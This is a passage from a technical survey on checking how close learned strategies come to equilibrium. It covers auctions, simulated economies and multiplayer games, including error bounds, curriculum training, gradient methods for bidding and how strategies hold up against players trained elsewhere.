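which is a straight line when plotted against the value. The best-response payoff at each value is the highest of all these lines, so it forms a convex curve. Between two neighbouring grid points, a convex curve never rises above the straight segment joining its ends. If the bidder's strategy uses the same bid throughout that interval, its current payoff there is also a straight line. The gain is then at most the difference between two straight lines, and that difference is largest at one end of the interval. Two checks therefore cover all the values in between. In the example, this gives a bound of 0.005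 for every interval, which is exactly right.

The argument requires payoffs that are linear in the bidder's value, and values that are bounded and independent across bidders. If values are correlated, a bidder's own value changes its beliefs about the other bids, so its expected payoff from a given bid is no longer linear in its value.

Bosshard and colleagues ran their algorithm 50 times on each of 16 versions of an auction with three bidders and two goods. ε was below 0.00001 in all 800 runs. For the eight versions with independent values, they compared the upper bound with the largest gain found at the grid points, which is a lower bound. With 8,192 grid points, the two agreed to within the computer's rounding error. The other eight versions have only the lower estimate. The standard deviation of ε never exceeded 0.0000006, either across 50 random seeds for the search or across 50 for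 the verification.

However, the upper bound assumes exact best-response payoffs at each grid point, while the program estimates each payoff from 20,000 simulated sets of opponents and a local search over bids. *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* (Pieroth and Sandholm, 2024) points out this problem and also bounds the errors from the simulation and the search.

Their method draws N sets of opponents' values, turns them into bids using the frozen strategies, and tries every bid on a grid. The true gain is then, with high probability, at most

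largest average gain on the grid + allowance for sampling + allowance for the grid

The sampling allowance shrinks roughly as 1/√N. The grid allowance is harder to control because payoffs jump. Suppose every opponent bids exactly 0.5, ties lose, and 0.5 and 0.6 are neighboring grid points. A bidder with a value of 0.59 could earn almost 0.09 by bidding just above 0.5, but on the grid it can only lose or overpay, so the program finds no gain.

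Pieroth and Sandholm exclude such cases by requiring the opponents' bids to be spread out. The distribution of values must have no extreme concentrations, and each strategy must change neither too quickly nor too slowly as the value changes. If at most v of the N samples have a jump within a distance w of any given bid, then moving a bid by w changes its average payoff by at most

(N − v)/N · L·w + 2v/N

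where L is the steepest slope between jumps and payoffs lie between −1 and 1. A reserve price or a budget limit can make bidders with many different values submit the same bid, which breaks the condition.

The guarantee requires many samples to be useful. For a first-price auction with ten bidders and independent values, the formulas give an allowance for jumps of about 1.4 with a million samples at 85% confidence, even with an extremely fine grid. That bound is useless because no bidder could gain more than 1 in that auction. With 100 million samples, the allowance falls to about 0.15. In auctions where bidders can bid on any combination of goods, the bounds grow exponentially with the number of goods.

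When values are correlated, Pieroth and Sandholm bound only the gain averaged over the bidder's own possible values, which is weaker than a bound on the gain at each value. For example, a bidder who could gain 0.2 at 1% of its values and nothing elsewhere has an average gain of 0.002.

Much work on learning in auctions uses the same methods without the allowances for error. *Enabling First-Order Gradient-Based Learning for Equilibrium Computation in Markets* (Kohring, Pieroth and Bichler, 2023) tests an evenly spaced grid of bids against sampled opponents and reports the largest gain over all values and bidders. This is a reasonable estimate, but the grid can miss a better bid. As in other games, a tiny gain doesn't guarantee that the strategy is close to an equilibrium strategy. In the experiments of Bosshard and colleagues, bids differed from the known equilibrium by up to 0.0039, about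 400 times the target ε.

In a Markov game the deviating player chooses a whole policy, which makes an upper bound much harder to obtain. One exists in principle. With the others frozen, let V be any function of the state that satisfies

V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] for every state s and action a

Then no policy can earn more than V(s) from state s. But the condition must hold in every state, and if it fails by up to δ, the bound rises by δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a violation of 0.01 per step adds 1 to the bound. When V is a neural network's estimate in a simulated economy, nobody can check the condition in every state.

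### One player or the whole type

Curry, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train an economy with 100 consumers, 10 firms and a government. The consumers share one network and the firms share another. To test how close the result is to equilibrium, the researchers retrain one type's network while the other types stay frozen. The resulting improvements were below 10% of what each type had gained in training, and the researchers describe them as a lower bound on ε in a game between types. They also warn that the best policy for a type may not be a best response for any of its members.

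Even when a type uses the best policy for all its players to share, a single player may gain by deviating alone. In a public-goods game, for example, each of 100 players may pay 1, and every payment gives all 100 players 0.02. If everyone pays, each receives 2 and nets 1. If everyone pays with probability p, each nets p on average, so always paying is the best shared policy. But a player who alone stops paying still receives 1.98 from the other 99, a gain of 0.98.

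| Profile | Most that one player can gain alone | Most that the type can gain together |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays | 0.98 | 0 |
| Nobody pays | 0 | 1 |

A type-level test accepts the first profile, which is nowhere near a Nash equilibrium, and rejects the second, which is one.

Retraining a shared network doesn't necessarily measure the type's gain either. The usual update follows each player's own incentive, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and because the network is shared, it makes every player less likely to pay. If everyone pays at first, retraining ends with nobody paying, and the mean reward falls from 1 to 0. The measured change is −1, although the type's true gain is 0 and an individual's is 0.98. A best response can never earn less than the policy it replaces, because keeping the old policy is always an option, so a negative change shows that training was not maximising the quantity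 being measured.

A rise in the mean reward can also overstate what a player would gain by deviating alone. In the two-player stag hunt of the previous section, suppose both players hunt with probability 0.76. A player who alone switches to always hunting gains only 0.01, but retraining their shared network makes both players always hunt and raises the mean reward by 0.97. The change in a type's mean reward is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on any player's individual gain. Curry and colleagues saw consumers' utility fall in some of their tests, which they attribute to consumers competing for a limited supply of goods.

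A player's gain from a new policy can be measured only if no other player in the game uses it. Theory must also treat average reward and individual incentives separately. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (Li, Wang and Jin, 2026) trains a common policy for a population of identical players to raise their average reward. One of its theorems bounds the gap between that average and the best possible, and another shows that the policy is an approximate mean-field Nash equilibrium, with an error that shrinks like 1/√N as the number of players N grows.

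If the members of a type differ, training a separate network for each could take too much compute. A researcher can instead train one new network that receives the member's parameters as input. In each game, one randomly chosen member uses this network and everyone else keeps the old policy, so the network never learns to rely on several members changing together. The researcher then has to measure each member's gain separately, because an average would dilute a large gain for one member.

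### What a report of ε should state

Bosshard and colleagues argue that any reported ε must come with the settings of the program that computed it. For a game with many asymmetric players, a reader needs at least the following:

- Whether ε is the maximum, the sum or the average of the players' gains, and whether it is also an average over their private information. Each type's largest gain should appear next to that type's usual payoff.
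- Whether one player deviated or a whole type did, and which actions and policies the deviator could use.
- Whether the figure is an estimate, a lower bound or an upper bound. An upper bound needs its assumptions, and a statement of which sampling and search errors it covers.
- For a learned test, the algorithms, starting points, number of seeds and training games per responder, with the gain at several budgets and the result against a policy known to be weak.
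- The number of fresh games behind the final figure, and its standard error.

A usable statement might read: "The largest gain we found for any single firm was 0.04, or 2% of its payoff. We trained three kinds of responder with five seeds each, for a million games per run. We then measured the best one on 50,000 new games, with a standard error of 0.002. The measured gain is a lower bound on ε."

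## What has the method found in simulated economies and auctions?

Learned strategies are easier to check in auctions than in simulated economies, because economists have worked out the exact equilibria of some auctions but rarely those of simulated economies. Training is also harder in simulated economies, because the players set one another's prices, wages and taxes while all of them are still learning.

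### An economy that tends to shut down

The economy of Curry and colleagues, the earlier example of testing by type, is a real-business-cycle model, a standard kind of macroeconomic model in which households work and consume and firms turn labour and capital into goods. In this version, a government also taxes households and firms. Each step represents three months.

- Each of the 100 consumers chooses how many hours to work (up to 1,040), for which firm, and how much of each firm's good to order.
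- Each of the 10 firms sets the next quarter's price (0 to 2,500) and wage (0 to 44). Firms start with different amounts of capital, and some depend on labour more than others.
- The government sets one tax rate on wages and one on profits, and shares the revenue equally among consumers. Its reward is a measure of social welfare, either the consumers' total utility alone or that total plus the firms' profits at a small weight.

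Models of this kind usually assume that prices adjust until supply meets demand, but Curry and colleagues do not. If consumers order more of a good than its firm has in stock, the simulation gives each consumer the same fraction of their order. The firms therefore have to discover sensible prices and wages, and they may fail.

Training often failed when every player learned independently from the start. The paper's settings suggest why. An hour of work costs a consumer 0.005 units of utility, so 520 hours cost 2.6. At a wage of 11 and a price of 1,000, the pay for those hours buys 5.7 units of goods, which provide more than 5 units of utility. At a price of 2,500 it buys 2.3 units, which are worth less than the effort, and at a wage of zero it buys nothing. Untrained firms set prices and wages more or less at random, so consumers can easily learn that work isn't worth the effort. Once they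 stop working, firms have nothing to sell and nobody has an income to spend. A firm then earns the same at any price, so its experience gives it no reason to lower the price again. Curry and colleagues cite an earlier model by Sinitskaya and Tesfatsion (2015) that could collapse in the same way, even with only a few learning consumers and firms.

Their remedy is a staged curriculum, in which the types start to learn one after another:

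| Stage | Who learns | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Consumers | Prices and wages stay fixed above zero, and taxes stay at zero |
| 2 | Consumers | The permitted range of prices and wages widens, while untrained firms choose within it |
| 3 | Consumers and firms | Firms start to pursue profit |
| 4 | Consumers and firms | The permitted range of tax rates widens from zero, while an untrained government chooses within it |
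| 5 | All three types | The government starts to pursue welfare |

The penalty for working also starts low and rises, so that consumers don't give up on work before they have learned what wages can buy. Each type of player starts learning with a large bonus for randomness, whose coefficient decays from 0.5 to 0.1. A new firm therefore can't exploit consumers faster than they can adapt. Consumers learn before firms because they react to prices, and both learn before the player that sets taxes because they react to taxes.

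Training collapsed much more often without the curriculum. In a typical run with it, the firms used their market power as soon as they began to learn, raising prices and cutting wages, and profits rose at the consumers' expense. Profits rose again when the government began to learn, because its measure of welfare included profits.

### How close to equilibrium, and which equilibrium?

Curry and colleagues retrained one type of player at a time, as described earlier. Over ten random seeds, the worst-case improvement was under 3% for consumers, under 10% for firms and under 1% for the government. Without a few anomalous runs, the figures were under 0.2%, under 5% and under 0.1%. Retraining in the middle of the original run produced much larger improvements, so the learners had moved closer to equilibrium by the end.

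Each percentage is a fraction of the reward that the type gained during training, not of its final reward. If a firm's reward rises from 2 to 10 in training and then to 10.8 in the test, the reported improvement is 10%, though the firm earns only 8% more than at the end of training. The denominator is least clear for consumers, whose reward fell after the firms began to learn. The percentages also measure gains for whole types, not for single players.

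An economy can also pass the test while performing badly. In the closed economy, where firms can sell only to consumers, most runs ended with very low wages and little work, production or consumption. Curry and colleagues' test accepted these outcomes as approximate equilibria. One run did far better, with much more work and consumption. As in the stag hunt, learners tended to settle where no type could improve matters by itself.

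The open economy adds an export market that buys a limited quantity of each good at any price above a minimum. A firm that charges too much for consumers still sells something, so it keeps receiving useful feedback. Outcomes in this economy varied widely. Across runs, consumption fell as prices rose (r² = 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation), and people worked fewer hours at lower wages, though this link was weaker (r² = 0.19). Some firms charged high prices throughout and depended on exports, while others cut their prices halfway through and began selling to consumers. Firms that relied heavily on labour tended to pay less and charge more towards the end.

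Curry and colleagues also compared the learned tax policy with fixed tax rates between 20% and 80%. The best fixed policy reached a welfare score of 3,160. The learned policies scored between 3,000 and 4,000, and they report that the best one beat the best fixed policy by almost 15%. A score of 4,000 would be a 27% gain, so the top of that range is probably rounded. Some learned policies did worse than the best fixed one, so the reported gain applies only to the best run. Part of the difference may also come from which equilibrium each run reached. Comparing the full spread of outcomes under each policy would separate this from the effect of the taxes.

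The researchers call their method an exploratory tool and say that nobody should use this version to make policy. Their test gives only a lower bound on ε. Their curriculum steers learning away from shutdown, but it may also bias which of the other outcomes learning reaches. They treat the relations between prices, wages and work as correlations, because every variable in the simulation affects the others.

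### Households with known answers

Gabriele, Glielmo and Taboga (2025), in *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, started instead from models that economists can already solve. Only households learn. A formula sets output Y, the interest rate rᵢ and the wage wᵢ of household i:

Y = A · K^0.36 · L^0.64

rᵢ = 0.36 · (Y/K) · κᵢ and wᵢ = 0.64 · (Y/L) · λᵢ

A is the level of technology, which fluctuates. K and L are average capital and labour, weighted by how productive each household's capital (κᵢ) and labour (λᵢ) are. Each period, a household chooses how much to work and what fraction of its wealth to consume, and keeps the rest as capital for the next period. It gets utility from consumption and leisure. All households share one network, which can take their productivities as input. This economy is much less likely to shut down than the previous one, because the formula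 raises wages when labour becomes scarce.

The researchers first tested the method on an economy with a single household and capital that wears out completely each period. The exact solution is to consume 1 − 0.36 × 0.95 = 65.8% of wealth, where 0.95 is the discount factor, and the learner settled near this after about 10,000 steps. When capital wears out more slowly, there is no exact formula, but the learned choices and the response of consumption to a sudden change in technology both agreed with results from Dynare, the standard software for such models.

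The third check used the Krusell–Smith model of 1998, in which households start identical but become unequal because some lose their jobs. Krusell and Smith assumed that next period's total capital is a linear function of today's, and adjusted the coefficients until they were consistent with how households behaved. With 20 learning households, the same linear relation appeared without being assumed (R² above 0.99). The learners also reproduced the finding that poor households consume a much larger share of their wealth than rich ones.

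Inequality matched less closely. The Gini index, which is 0 when all households own the same amount and approaches 1 when one household owns everything, was 0.18 in the main run and 0.25 in the original calculation. Across eight runs it ranged from about 0.17 to 0.4. Having only 20 households could cause a mismatch, because a household with a twentieth of all capital lowers its own return by about 0.3% when it saves 10% more, whereas in the original model no household can move the interest rate. This effect appears small, since households earned about the same reward in runs with up to 500 households as in runs with 20.

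Gabriele and colleagues then made the households differ from the start. They gave 14 of the 20 households a capital productivity of 1, three a higher one and three a lower one:

| Capital productivity of the three groups | Gini index of wealth |
|---|---|
| All 1 | 0.18 |
| 0.8, 1 and 1.2 | 0.33 |
| 0, 1 and 1.2 | 0.61 |

Households whose capital earned nothing learned to spend almost everything they had. Economists often build this "hand-to-mouth" behaviour into their models as a rule, but here the households learned it. In the largest experiment, 529 households each had a different combination of capital and labour productivity, and training took about two hours on one ordinary processor. Soft actor-critic, which rewards randomness and learns from stored experience, was reliable at every size, while PPO did poorly with few households and DDPG did poorly with many. According to its title,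 *JaxMARL-BC* (2026), a newer system for macroeconomic models, takes seconds.

The evidence is strongest for problems that exact dynamic programming can feasibly solve, where learning is least needed. Rawat finds that dynamic programming generally matches or beats reinforcement learning on these problems. The main reason to use learning is to study unequal economies, but these have no reference solution. Gabriele and colleagues report rewards for them, but rewards don't show whether an unusual household could do better with a different policy.

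### Bidding for drug contracts

Historical data provide another check. *ProcureGym* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulates China's national drug procurement, in which firms bid to supply a guaranteed quantity of a drug and the lowest bidders split that quantity equally. All bidders also sell to the rest of the market at prices tied to their bids, so a low bid wins volume but reduces the firm's margin on everything it sells. The data cover 325 drugs and 2,267 drug-firm pairs, with firms ranging from small makers of generics to the original developers. The firms' true costs are secret, so the simulation draws costs at random based on the type of firm and whether it makes its own active ingredient.

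Simulations with firms trained by PPO, using either separate critics or a central one, correctly identified about 75% of the historical winners. Simulations with firms run by a large language model identified 66%, and those with firms following hand-written rules identified 64%. The trained firms also made the highest profits. As one would expect, they bid lower when the guaranteed quantity was larger and higher when the price ceiling was raised.

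An accuracy of 75% is a modest improvement on chance, because for most drugs between 50% and 80% of the bidders won. If three of five bidders win and a program names three at random, 60% of its choices will be right on average. The four methods also differed little in predicting prices, each explaining between 76% and 79% of the variation in bids. This is probably because every bid had to lie between the firm's cost and the ceiling, and these differ greatly from drug to drug.

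Matching history also doesn't test whether the strategies are in equilibrium. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real firms may bid badly, in which case even a perfect equilibrium would predict their bids poorly. They don't measure how much any firm could gain by changing its bid, and they model only the firms' choices, not those of the government and hospitals.

Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Economic World Model*, aim only to fit data. Their simulated households imitate the choices of real households in survey data, and a model fitted to national statistics calculates the consequences. The simulated and real distributions of household consumption overlap by 94.9%, and one-year forecasts of output, consumption and productive capital for 2024 were within 0.8% of the actual figures. Changes in individual working hours and sudden turning points, such as the 2020 pandemic, were harder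 to predict. The households don't optimise anything, and the model can forecast well without being near an equilibrium. However, the households' simulated responses to a new policy are based on how people behaved under old ones.

### Why ordinary gradients drive bids to zero

Auctions allow a stricter test because some have exact solutions. In the previous section's first-price auction, for example, two bidders have values between 0 and 1, and each bids half its value in equilibrium.

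Training a bidding network on the slope of the bidder's payoff with respect to its bid in each simulated auction never gives the network a reason to bid more. A losing bidder gets 0 and would still get 0 after a tiny change in its bid, so the slope is 0. A winning bidder would have paid less with a slightly lower bid, so the slope is −1. Heidekrüger, Sutterer and colleagues (2021) trained networks this way in *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions*, and all bidders ended up bidding zero.

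More samples don't help. If the rival bids half its value, a bid of b wins with probability 2b, so a bidder with value v expects (v − b) · 2b. The slope of this expected payoff is

−2b + 2(v − b)

The first term is the saving from bidding less when the bidder would win anyway, and the second is the benefit of winning more often. Averaging the slopes of single auctions gives only the first term. For a bidder with value 0.8 and a bid of 0.2, the true slope is +0.8 but the averaged slope is −0.4, so the program lowers a bid that it should raise.

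Neural pseudogradient ascent (NPGA), the method of Heidekrüger and colleagues, averages payoffs before comparing them. For each bidder, it makes 64 copies of the network and adds a little random noise εₚ to the parameters θ of each copy. It runs a batch of up to 262,144 simulated auctions to find the average payoff φₚ of each copy against the other bidders' current strategies. The direction of the update is

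(1/(64σ²)) · Σₚ φₚ · εₚ

where σ is the size of the noise. Noise that led to higher payoffs gets more weight, so the parameters move towards it. In the example, bidding 0.2 earns 0.24 on average and bidding 0.25 earns 0.275, so copies that bid a little more score better. The method only needs to run the auction and never differentiates it.

REINFORCE also avoids the problem, because it uses only the payoffs and not their slopes. But it requires bidders to randomize their bids, and its estimates become very noisy as they approach an equilibrium in which a bidder with a given value always makes the same bid.

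Kohring and colleagues change the auction instead. Bidder i receives a share of the item equal to

exp(bᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(bⱼ/λ)

and pays the same share of the price. With λ = 0.01 and a rival bid of 0.50, a bid of 0.49 gets 27% of the item and a bid of 0.50 gets half, so a losing bidder now has a reason to bid more. Ordinary gradients therefore work. They prove that, under regularity conditions, an approximate equilibrium of the smoothed auction is also one of the original, with an extra error proportional to λ at most. A very small λ brings back the jump and makes the gradients noisy, and values just below 0.01 worked best.

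The smoothed method was also faster, taking 0.012 seconds per update in first-price auctions of eight separate items, compared with 0.206 for NPGA. After 2,000 updates, its bids had a root mean square error of 0.036, compared with 0.104 for NPGA and 0.187 for REINFORCE, on values between 0 and 1.

### How close the learned bids come

Heidekrüger and colleagues tested NPGA in 21 auction settings, 18 of which have known equilibria. The table shows four first-price auctions for one item. The average gain is the mean over a bidder's possible values, and the largest gain is the highest gain at any single value tested. Both are estimates from a grid of 1,024 alternative bids.

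| Values | Bidders | Typical error in the bid | Average gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread, 0 to 10 | 2 | 0.007 | 0.0011 | 0.006 |
| Evenly spread, 0 to 10 | 10 | 0.030 | 0.0003 | 0.005 |
| Normal, mean 15, standard deviation 10 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.044 | 0.44 |
| Normal, mean 15, standard deviation 10 | 10 | 1.88 | 0.012 | 2.17 |

In the last row the bids are far from the equilibrium bids, yet the average gain is tiny. A bidder with a low value almost never beats nine others, so training teaches it little about what to bid, and its mistakes barely lower its payoff. The largest gain probably comes from very high values, which seldom occur. NPGA maximises the payoff averaged over all values, so rare ones have little influence on training. The researchers also expect their estimate of the largest gain to be pessimistic.

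To estimate the gains, each check simulates about 17 billion auctions per bidder, roughly a thousand times as many as one learning update, so the researchers ran a check only once every 100 updates.

The proof of convergence explains little of this success. It requires a special kind of network that the experiments don't use, and it requires the slope of each bidder's expected payoff to fall as its bid rises, whatever the others do. The second condition can't hold everywhere, although Heidekrüger and colleagues report that a numerical check agreed with it in all their auctions. For example, with three bidders and values between 0 and 1, the equilibrium is to bid two thirds of one's value. A bidder with value v who bids b against two such rivals has an expected payoff of 2.25b²(v − b), and its slope rises with b as long as b is below v/3.

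### Bidders with different roles

In NPGA, each bidder has its own strategy and updates it using its own payoffs, so bidders can want different items and draw their values from different distributions.

The standard test has two small local bidders and one global bidder. Each local bidder wants one of two items and values it at up to 1. The global bidder wants both together and values the pair at up to 2. The local bidders win if their bids add up to more than the global bid, so each would like the other to bid high. Exact equilibria are known for three payment rules of a kind used in radio spectrum auctions, and under all three the global bidder bids its true value. The learned local bids were within 0.008 of equilibrium and the global bids within 0.05. Using the learned strategy against equilibrium bidders reduced a bidder's payoff by at most about 0.0003.

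No exact equilibrium is known for this auction when winners pay their own bids. In that case, the estimated average gain was 0.0009 for a local bidder and 0.0016 for the global bidder, or about 0.6% and 0.4% of their earnings.

A larger version has four local and two global bidders competing for six items, and each bidder wants two partly overlapping bundles. Under the first-price rule, the average gain was 0.0015 for local bidders and 0.0010 for global bidders, again below 1% of their payoffs. The largest gain at any single value was about 0.011. The earlier method of Bosshard and colleagues reached 0.0037 on that stricter measure, but it used 54,384 hours of processor time, while NPGA took 81 minutes on one graphics card.

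The payment rule can affect speed more than the number of bidders does. Under one of the spectrum-style rules, the program must solve two optimisation problems to calculate the payments in every simulated auction. Each update then took 275 seconds instead of one, even with much smaller batches. At that rate, 1,000 updates took more than three days, which made the method too slow for real spectrum auctions.

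*Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (2023) extends self-play to auctions with several rounds and finds asymmetric bidding strategies in sequential sales that nobody had described before. It also reports that NPGA has found equilibria in single-round auctions with asymmetric bidders and in markets where buyers and sellers bid, some of which have infinitely many equilibria.

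The method has less theoretical support when bidders are asymmetric. *Finding mixed-strategy equilibria of continuous-action games without gradients using randomized policy networks* (2022) argues that if identical bidders all use the same strategy, the auction becomes a potential game, and gradient ascent with suitable step sizes reaches at least a local approximate equilibrium. This argument covers most of the paper's experiments but not its auction in which bidders have different information.

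*Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (2026) contrasts the general theory of learning in games, with its many examples of cycles and chaos, with the many auction experiments that end near equilibrium. One possible explanation for the experimental results is that learners with low regret approach a coarse correlated equilibrium. *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (2026) finds that this explains the results in all-pay auctions, where everyone pays their bid, win or lose. In first-price auctions, however, the set of coarse correlated equilibria can remain large and include outcomes far from the Nash equilibrium, although gradient learners reliably end close to it. The paper proposes a smaller set, based only on the kinds of change that a gradient step can make, and leaves open whether a still smaller one would predict the outcome better.

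*Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games* (2026) proves that, in a class of bidding and pricing games, the strategies themselves converge, not only their averages. The proof covers players who learn in exactly the same way. It does not apply if players estimate their payoffs independently and differ in starting points, noise or learning rates, even when the game is symmetric.

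## Do near-equilibrium strategies hold up against players trained elsewhere?

The tests described so far change one player's policy, or one type's, and keep the others fixed. But a policy may also face players it didn't train with, as when a poker program plays professionals or a bidding strategy enters an auction against firms that learned to bid on their own. A total gap of zero doesn't protect the policy in these cases, because all the other players have changed.

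In two-player zero-sum games this hardly matters. Let (x*, y*) be an equilibrium that pays the row player v. The column player can't gain by leaving y*, and whatever the column player fails to gain, the row player fails to lose, so

u(x*, y) ≥ u(x*, y*) = v for every strategy y

In a two-player zero-sum game, the row player's equilibrium strategy earns at least the game's value v against any opponent, however that opponent learned. This guarantee generally doesn't hold with three players, because two opponents can change strategy at the same time, and a change that hurts one player may not lower the payoff of the player who makes it.

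### The majority game

*Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a small game to show that an equilibrium strategy can lose every round against players trained elsewhere. Three players each choose 0 or 1. If all choose the same number, everyone gets 0. Otherwise the two in the majority get 1/2 each and the odd one out loses 1. Everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone loses 1, and so is everyone choosing 1. A player who learned in a group that settled on 0 loses 1 in every round when seated with two players who settled on 1, although each of the three is following an exact equilibrium strategy.

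Randomising limits a player's losses. A player who picks 0 with probability p loses p per round on average against two players who always pick 1, and 1 − p against two who always pick 0. Choosing by coin toss therefore gives the best guarantee, but it can still lose 0.5 per round on average.

A modest goal in such games is an equal share of the total payoff. If n players have identical positions and their payoffs always add up to C, each should be able to average C/n, which is 0 in the majority game. Ge and colleagues prove that in some games a learner cannot achieve even this unless its opponents all use the same strategy and change it slowly enough for the learner to adapt.

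A learner can lose whatever it does when its opponents play different strategies from each other. In one three-player game, each player chooses A, B or C. If two players choose A and one chooses B, or the reverse, the odd one out wins 2 and the others lose 1 each. If all three choose differently, whoever chose C loses 1 and the others win 1/2 each. All other combinations pay 0. Against one opponent who always plays A and another who always plays B, the learner loses 1 with every action. The opponents cause this loss without adapting to the learner or sharing a random signal.

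Speed matters in the majority game, for example, because if both opponents can see the learner's strategy and switch together, they can limit the learner's payoff to −0.5 or less.

When both conditions hold, an equal share is always available, for a simple reason. If all the opponents play x, the learner can play x too. Everyone is then in the same position, so each gets 0 on average, and the learner's best response can only do better. In symbols,

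min over x of max over x₁ of U₁(x₁, x, …, x) = 0

where U₁ is the learner's payoff. The learner moves second here, after finding out what the others do. Its best response need not belong to any equilibrium, and Ge and colleagues propose this quantity as the target in place of one. The goal is related to what Rawat calls safety, a payoff at least as high as the equilibrium value. It is one of five aims that researchers have set for multi-agent learning, and no algorithm meets all five in general games.

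On a gaming site with many users, playing random opponents is close to playing identical ones. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and the site draws a player's n − 1 opponents at random from N users, the player's expected payoff is within 2(n − 2)²/N of what it would get against n − 1 copies of the users' average strategy. At a six-player table on a site with 10,000 users, that bound is 0.0032. One newcomer also has little effect on how thousands of people play.

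Against opponents who never change, the no-regret rule Hedge guarantees an equal share to within an error of about 1/√T after T rounds. If the opponents drift, let V be the total amount by which the learner's payoffs shift. An adaptive version of Hedge gets within an error of order (V/T)^(1/3) of the best response in each round. A cruder method, copying what one opponent did in the previous round, averages no worse than −(V + 1)/T. With 10,000 rounds and V = 100, the errors are 0.22 (before constants and logarithms) for adaptive Hedge and 0.01 for copying. Copying is safer when opponents change fast, but its target is only to break even. Ge and colleagues prove that neither error can shrink much faster than this in the worst case.

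The experiments compare Hedge, trained directly against the opponents' strategy, with the training methods behind several well-known game programs: self-play from scratch, self-play that starts from a copy of the opponents' strategy, and self-play that starts from that copy and is penalized for moving away from it. In the majority game, the opponents chose 1 with probability 0.51, so always choosing 1 earns about 0.01 per round and always choosing 0 loses about 0.01. Hedge learned to choose 1 in all 100 runs. The self-play methods ended at 0 in 42% to 52% of runs, depending on the version, because the starting point was close to the boundary between the two equilibria's basins of attraction.

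The other game had 30 players. One of its actions, C, does very well if few players choose A and very badly otherwise. The opponents chose A 40% of the time, B 60% and C almost never. Everybody playing C is an equilibrium, and every version of self-play converged to C, but it lost 12.67 per round against these opponents. Hedge chose B and won 1.

Ge and colleagues designed both games to make self-play fail. They also assumed that the learner knew its opponents' strategy, which a real player would have to estimate. Hedge's strategies were also easy to exploit. A player who always chose 1 would lose 1 per round to two opponents who switched to 0. For games with different roles, the equal-share results apply only if the roles are assigned at random and the payoffs have a constant sum, so they would not fit an economy of firms and households well.

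### Vulnerability and subgame stability

MacQueen and Wright measure how much a player can lose when strangers replace the partners it trained with. They call this the strategy's vulnerability:

Vulᵢ(s) = uᵢ(s) − min uᵢ(sᵢ, s′₋ᵢ)

The minimum is taken over the strategies s′₋ᵢ that the strangers might use, with each stranger randomising independently. In the majority game, a player who always chooses 0 has vulnerability 0 − (−1) = 1. Restricting the strangers to strategies that self-play could have produced gives a less pessimistic figure.

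Self-play leads to a Nash equilibrium in constant-sum polymatrix games, but this does not guarantee that a player's strategy will hold up against opponents it did not train with, as MacQueen and Wright's example Offense-Defense shows. Player 0 can relax or defend. Players 1 and 2 can each attack player 0 or attack one another. Attacking player 0 while it relaxes takes β from it. If player 1 attacks player 0 while player 2 attacks player 1, player 2 takes β from player 1, and the same holds with their roles swapped. If players 1 and 2 attack each other, the attacks cancel out. Defending always gives player 0 a payoff of 0.

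If player 0 relaxes while players 1 and 2 attack each other, the game is in equilibrium and everybody gets 0. Player 1 has no reason to attack player 0 instead, because it would win β from player 0 but lose β to player 2. But if players 1 and 2 both attack player 0, player 0 loses 2β. Defending would have prevented this loss without lowering its payoff.

The equilibrium was fragile because it depended on a third player. In the two-player game between players 0 and 1 alone, player 1 would gain β by attacking. MacQueen and Wright call a profile γ-subgame stable if, in each of the two-player games that make up the whole, neither player could gain more than γ by switching. They then prove that, if every equilibrium of a constant-sum polymatrix game is γ-subgame stable, any strategy that no-regret self-play converges to satisfies

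Vulᵢ ≤ mᵢ·γ

where mᵢ is the number of two-player games that player i takes part in. Since payoffs are sums over pairs, strangers do the most harm when each does its worst in its own game with player i, and they don't have to coordinate. In each of these games the payoffs have a constant sum, so the stranger's gain is player i's loss, and the stranger can gain at most γ. In Offense-Defense, γ is β and player 0 is in two games, so the bound is 2β, which is exactly what player 0 can lose.

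Few real games are sums of two-player games. If every payoff in a game with n players is within δ of the payoff in a constant-sum polymatrix game whose approximate equilibria are also γ-subgame stable, the bound becomes

Vulᵢ ≤ (n − 1)γ + 2δ

The 2δ allows for an error of δ in player i's training payoff and another error of δ in its payoff against players trained elsewhere.

If players trained elsewhere also learned by self-play, the polymatrix approximation has to hold only for strategies that self-play produces. In MacQueen and Wright's game Bad Card, a dealer gives one of three players a bad card. If that player stays in, it wins the pot only if both others fold, which no sum of two-player payoffs can express. But folding a good card is dominated, and once the learners stop doing it, the remaining game is exactly a constant-sum polymatrix game.

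To test whether something similar happens in poker, MacQueen and Wright trained strategies for three-player Leduc poker with a fast version of CFR, starting from different random strategies. They grouped the trained strategies into 30 sets of 30 and fitted the closest suitable polymatrix game to each set. On average, δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004, which gives a bound of 2 × 0.004 + 2 × 0.009 = 0.026. When they played the strategies in each set against one another, the bounds were 1.9 to 3.1 times the largest loss they found, so that loss was roughly 0.01.

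The strategies were also closer to equilibrium than earlier work had suggested. No player could gain more than 0.013 by deviating, whereas a 2010 study had found a maximum gain of 0.130. In a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players develop private conventions, δ and γ were much higher.

The Leduc result is good evidence that separate runs of one algorithm can produce compatible strategies. The unfamiliar opponents all came from that algorithm, however, so the figures don't bound what a differently trained opponent could do. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that full Texas hold'em has the same structure among good players, but the game is too large for them to check.

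### Pluribus

Their conjecture is meant to explain the success of Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em that Brown and Sandholm presented in 2019 in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*. Brown and Sandholm chose to aim at beating strong human players rather than at finding an equilibrium. They explained this choice with a game in which players pick points on a ring and want to be as far from one another as possible. Every equilibrium spaces the players evenly, but there are infinitely many such equilibria, so players who each pick their own will probably not end up evenly spaced.

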